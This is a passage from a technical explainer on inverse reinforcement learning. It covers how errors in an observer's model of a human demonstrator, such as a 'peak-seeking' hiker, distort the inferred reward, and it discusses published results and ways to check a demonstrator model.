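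### How wrong a model can safely be

Since no model of a person is perfect, several researchers have asked whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it can cause a huge one. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the observer saw, and real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in such a targeted way.

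Their more hopeful theorem limits the average squared error in the reward to

(2/c) × (average divergence between the true and assumed policies).

The number c measures how sharply each action's probability responds to changes in the reward. The theorem requires the logarithm of that probability to be strictly concave in the reward parameters. A peak-seeker can violate this condition. If a route has one leg worth 9 and another worth θ, its peak stays at 9 as θ rises from 0 to 9, so the choice probabilities don't change and no positive c exists.

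Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee can be weak. If a person has a discount factor of 0.95, the observer assumes 0.99, and there are two actions with rewards of at most 1, the paper's formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 320 nats.

Experiments gave better results than these bounds. Hong and colleagues asked ten people to play a moon-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was. As the observer's model moved from a near-optimal pilot towards the imitation of the players, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. But these models were all blends of the near-optimal pilot and the imitation, so each change brought the model closer to the players' behaviour. A researcher improving a model by hand might fix one mistake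 and introduce another.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the observer's model of the demonstrator are harmless given unlimited data. If the observer assumes a perfectly rational demonstrator, no error is harmless. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the real demonstrator takes the optimal actions most often. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about β.

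A peak-seeker fails even the weaker condition. On the hiker's three trails, the rising route has the highest sum, but a noisy peak-seeker takes the trail with the spike most often. The Boltzmann model therefore gives no guarantee for peak-seekers, except in problems where the peak and the sum favour the same actions.

The same paper shows that an observer with the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities also loses the guarantee. That result requires the optimal policies to be exactly right, so it leaves open whether a slightly wrong discount factor does only slight harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the size of the error and concludes that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

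They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measured error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but may lead to the same behaviour. They also object that the hopeful theorem relies on a curvature condition that nobody has shown to be typical. Both groups agree that small modelling errors can be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether ordinary human biases cause such errors. A study of ten people playing one game can't settle that question.

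More data won't correct a wrong model of the demonstrator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a demonstrator acts on a slightly different reward from the true one, the resulting bias remains however many demonstrations are collected. Assuming the wrong noise level for the demonstrator is less serious, since it only rescales the reward.

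This analysis assumes that one nearby reward explains the person's behaviour in every environment, which excludes peak-seekers. In the previous section's duration test, a peak-seeking hiker favours a 9 over a 6 by the same odds whether the 6 lasts one leg or ten. A summed reward can match both choices only if the 6 is worth no more than a dull leg, but the hiker clearly prefers a 6 to a dull leg.

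### Learning the bias from behaviour

An observer who doesn't know a demonstrator's bias could try to learn it. Shah and colleagues tested this with 12 simulated demonstrators, none of them peak-seekers: an optimal one, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. The demonstrators moved through 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares, and the observer received 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a planner earned by acting on the inferred rewards. All four methods used the same kind of neural network to represent the demonstrator's planning.

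| Observer's approach | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner first, from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the neural network also introduced error. When the demonstrator was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the share from about 87% to 98.1%. But the exact planner was much more fragile, and the share dropped to 8.7% when the demonstrator was noisy, because the planner did not allow for mistakes.

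For peak-seekers, these results suggest a compromise in which the modeller writes down a few exact planners, such as a cumulative one and an extremal one, and uses the data to choose between them and fit α and β. This avoids the neural network's errors and allows for some bias, but works only if one of the planners is roughly right.

### Work with real people

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates people's biases from their behaviour, focusing on biases that come from what they pay attention to. It also notes that agents trained without any model of human biases cooperate poorly with people.

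*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead studies how to make people fit the model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) The researchers wanted people to compare paths either by the sum of their rewards or by how far each fell short of the best possible path. They randomly assigned people to see each path's score, receive training in how to judge paths, or answer a reworded question.

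The same design could test whether people can ignore peaks when asked. But if someone values a walk for its best view, asking them to judge it by the total changes their answer without revealing what they want.

Work on planners of this kind has had little influence on large language models. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on a 2019 paper about assisting people who are still learning their own preferences, related methods were too hard to apply to large models. Developers settled on a cruder approach, training a reward model on human preferences and then training a neural network to score well on it. The retrospective also describes the theory itself as not very fruitful, though this is one researcher's judgement. Cruder methods still have to assume something about how people's judgements relate to their rewards.

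### Checking a model of the demonstrator

Researchers can check which planner best describes a person by fitting each candidate to part of the person's behaviour and testing how well it predicts the rest. The test should use choices for which the planners' predictions differ, such as routes that differ in how long a good view lasts. Wang's comparison of two assumptions about robot supervisors, described earlier, is a check of this kind with real people.

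Good predictions alone don't show that the inferred reward is right. Shah and colleagues also tested their methods on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for an optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

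The method that best predicted the demonstrator's actions recovered almost nothing about the reward. Several actions are often equally good, so an exact planner can choose a different one than the demonstrator did and still have the right reward. A flexible planner can probably learn the demonstrator's habits while inferring a meaningless reward, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Predictive accuracy is a safer guide to whether the reward is right when each candidate planner has a fixed form and only one or two adjustable parameters.

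A more direct check uses tasks where the observer knows the reward. Psychologists often pay participants and assume they want as much money as possible. The observer can infer the reward from behaviour in such a task and compare the inference's log loss with the prior's. If the inference does worse, the planner is unsuitable, at least for that kind of task.

The comparison should also include a simple baseline, such as a coin toss. Suppose a hiker chooses ten times between one leg worth 9 and two legs worth 6 each, and takes the single leg six times. With β = 1, the average log loss per choice is 1.25 for a peak-seeking planner and 1.85 for a cumulative one. A coin toss does better than both, at 0.69. Fitting β to these ten choices afterwards lowers the peak-seeking planner's loss only to 0.67. Neither planner explains the hiker's choices, so the observer should keep the prior.

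An observer can build this caution into the inference by adding a candidate planner that ignores rewards and chooses at random. The previous section's peak-seeking hiker has a true θ of 8. If the observer considers only the random planner and a cumulative planner with β = 1, and gives them equal weight at the start, the log loss after the hiker takes the spike once is 1.79, compared with 15.0 without the random planner. Over many walks, the random planner predicts this hiker's choices better than the cumulative planner does at any θ, so it gains weight and the probabilities of the four values of θ return to 25% each.
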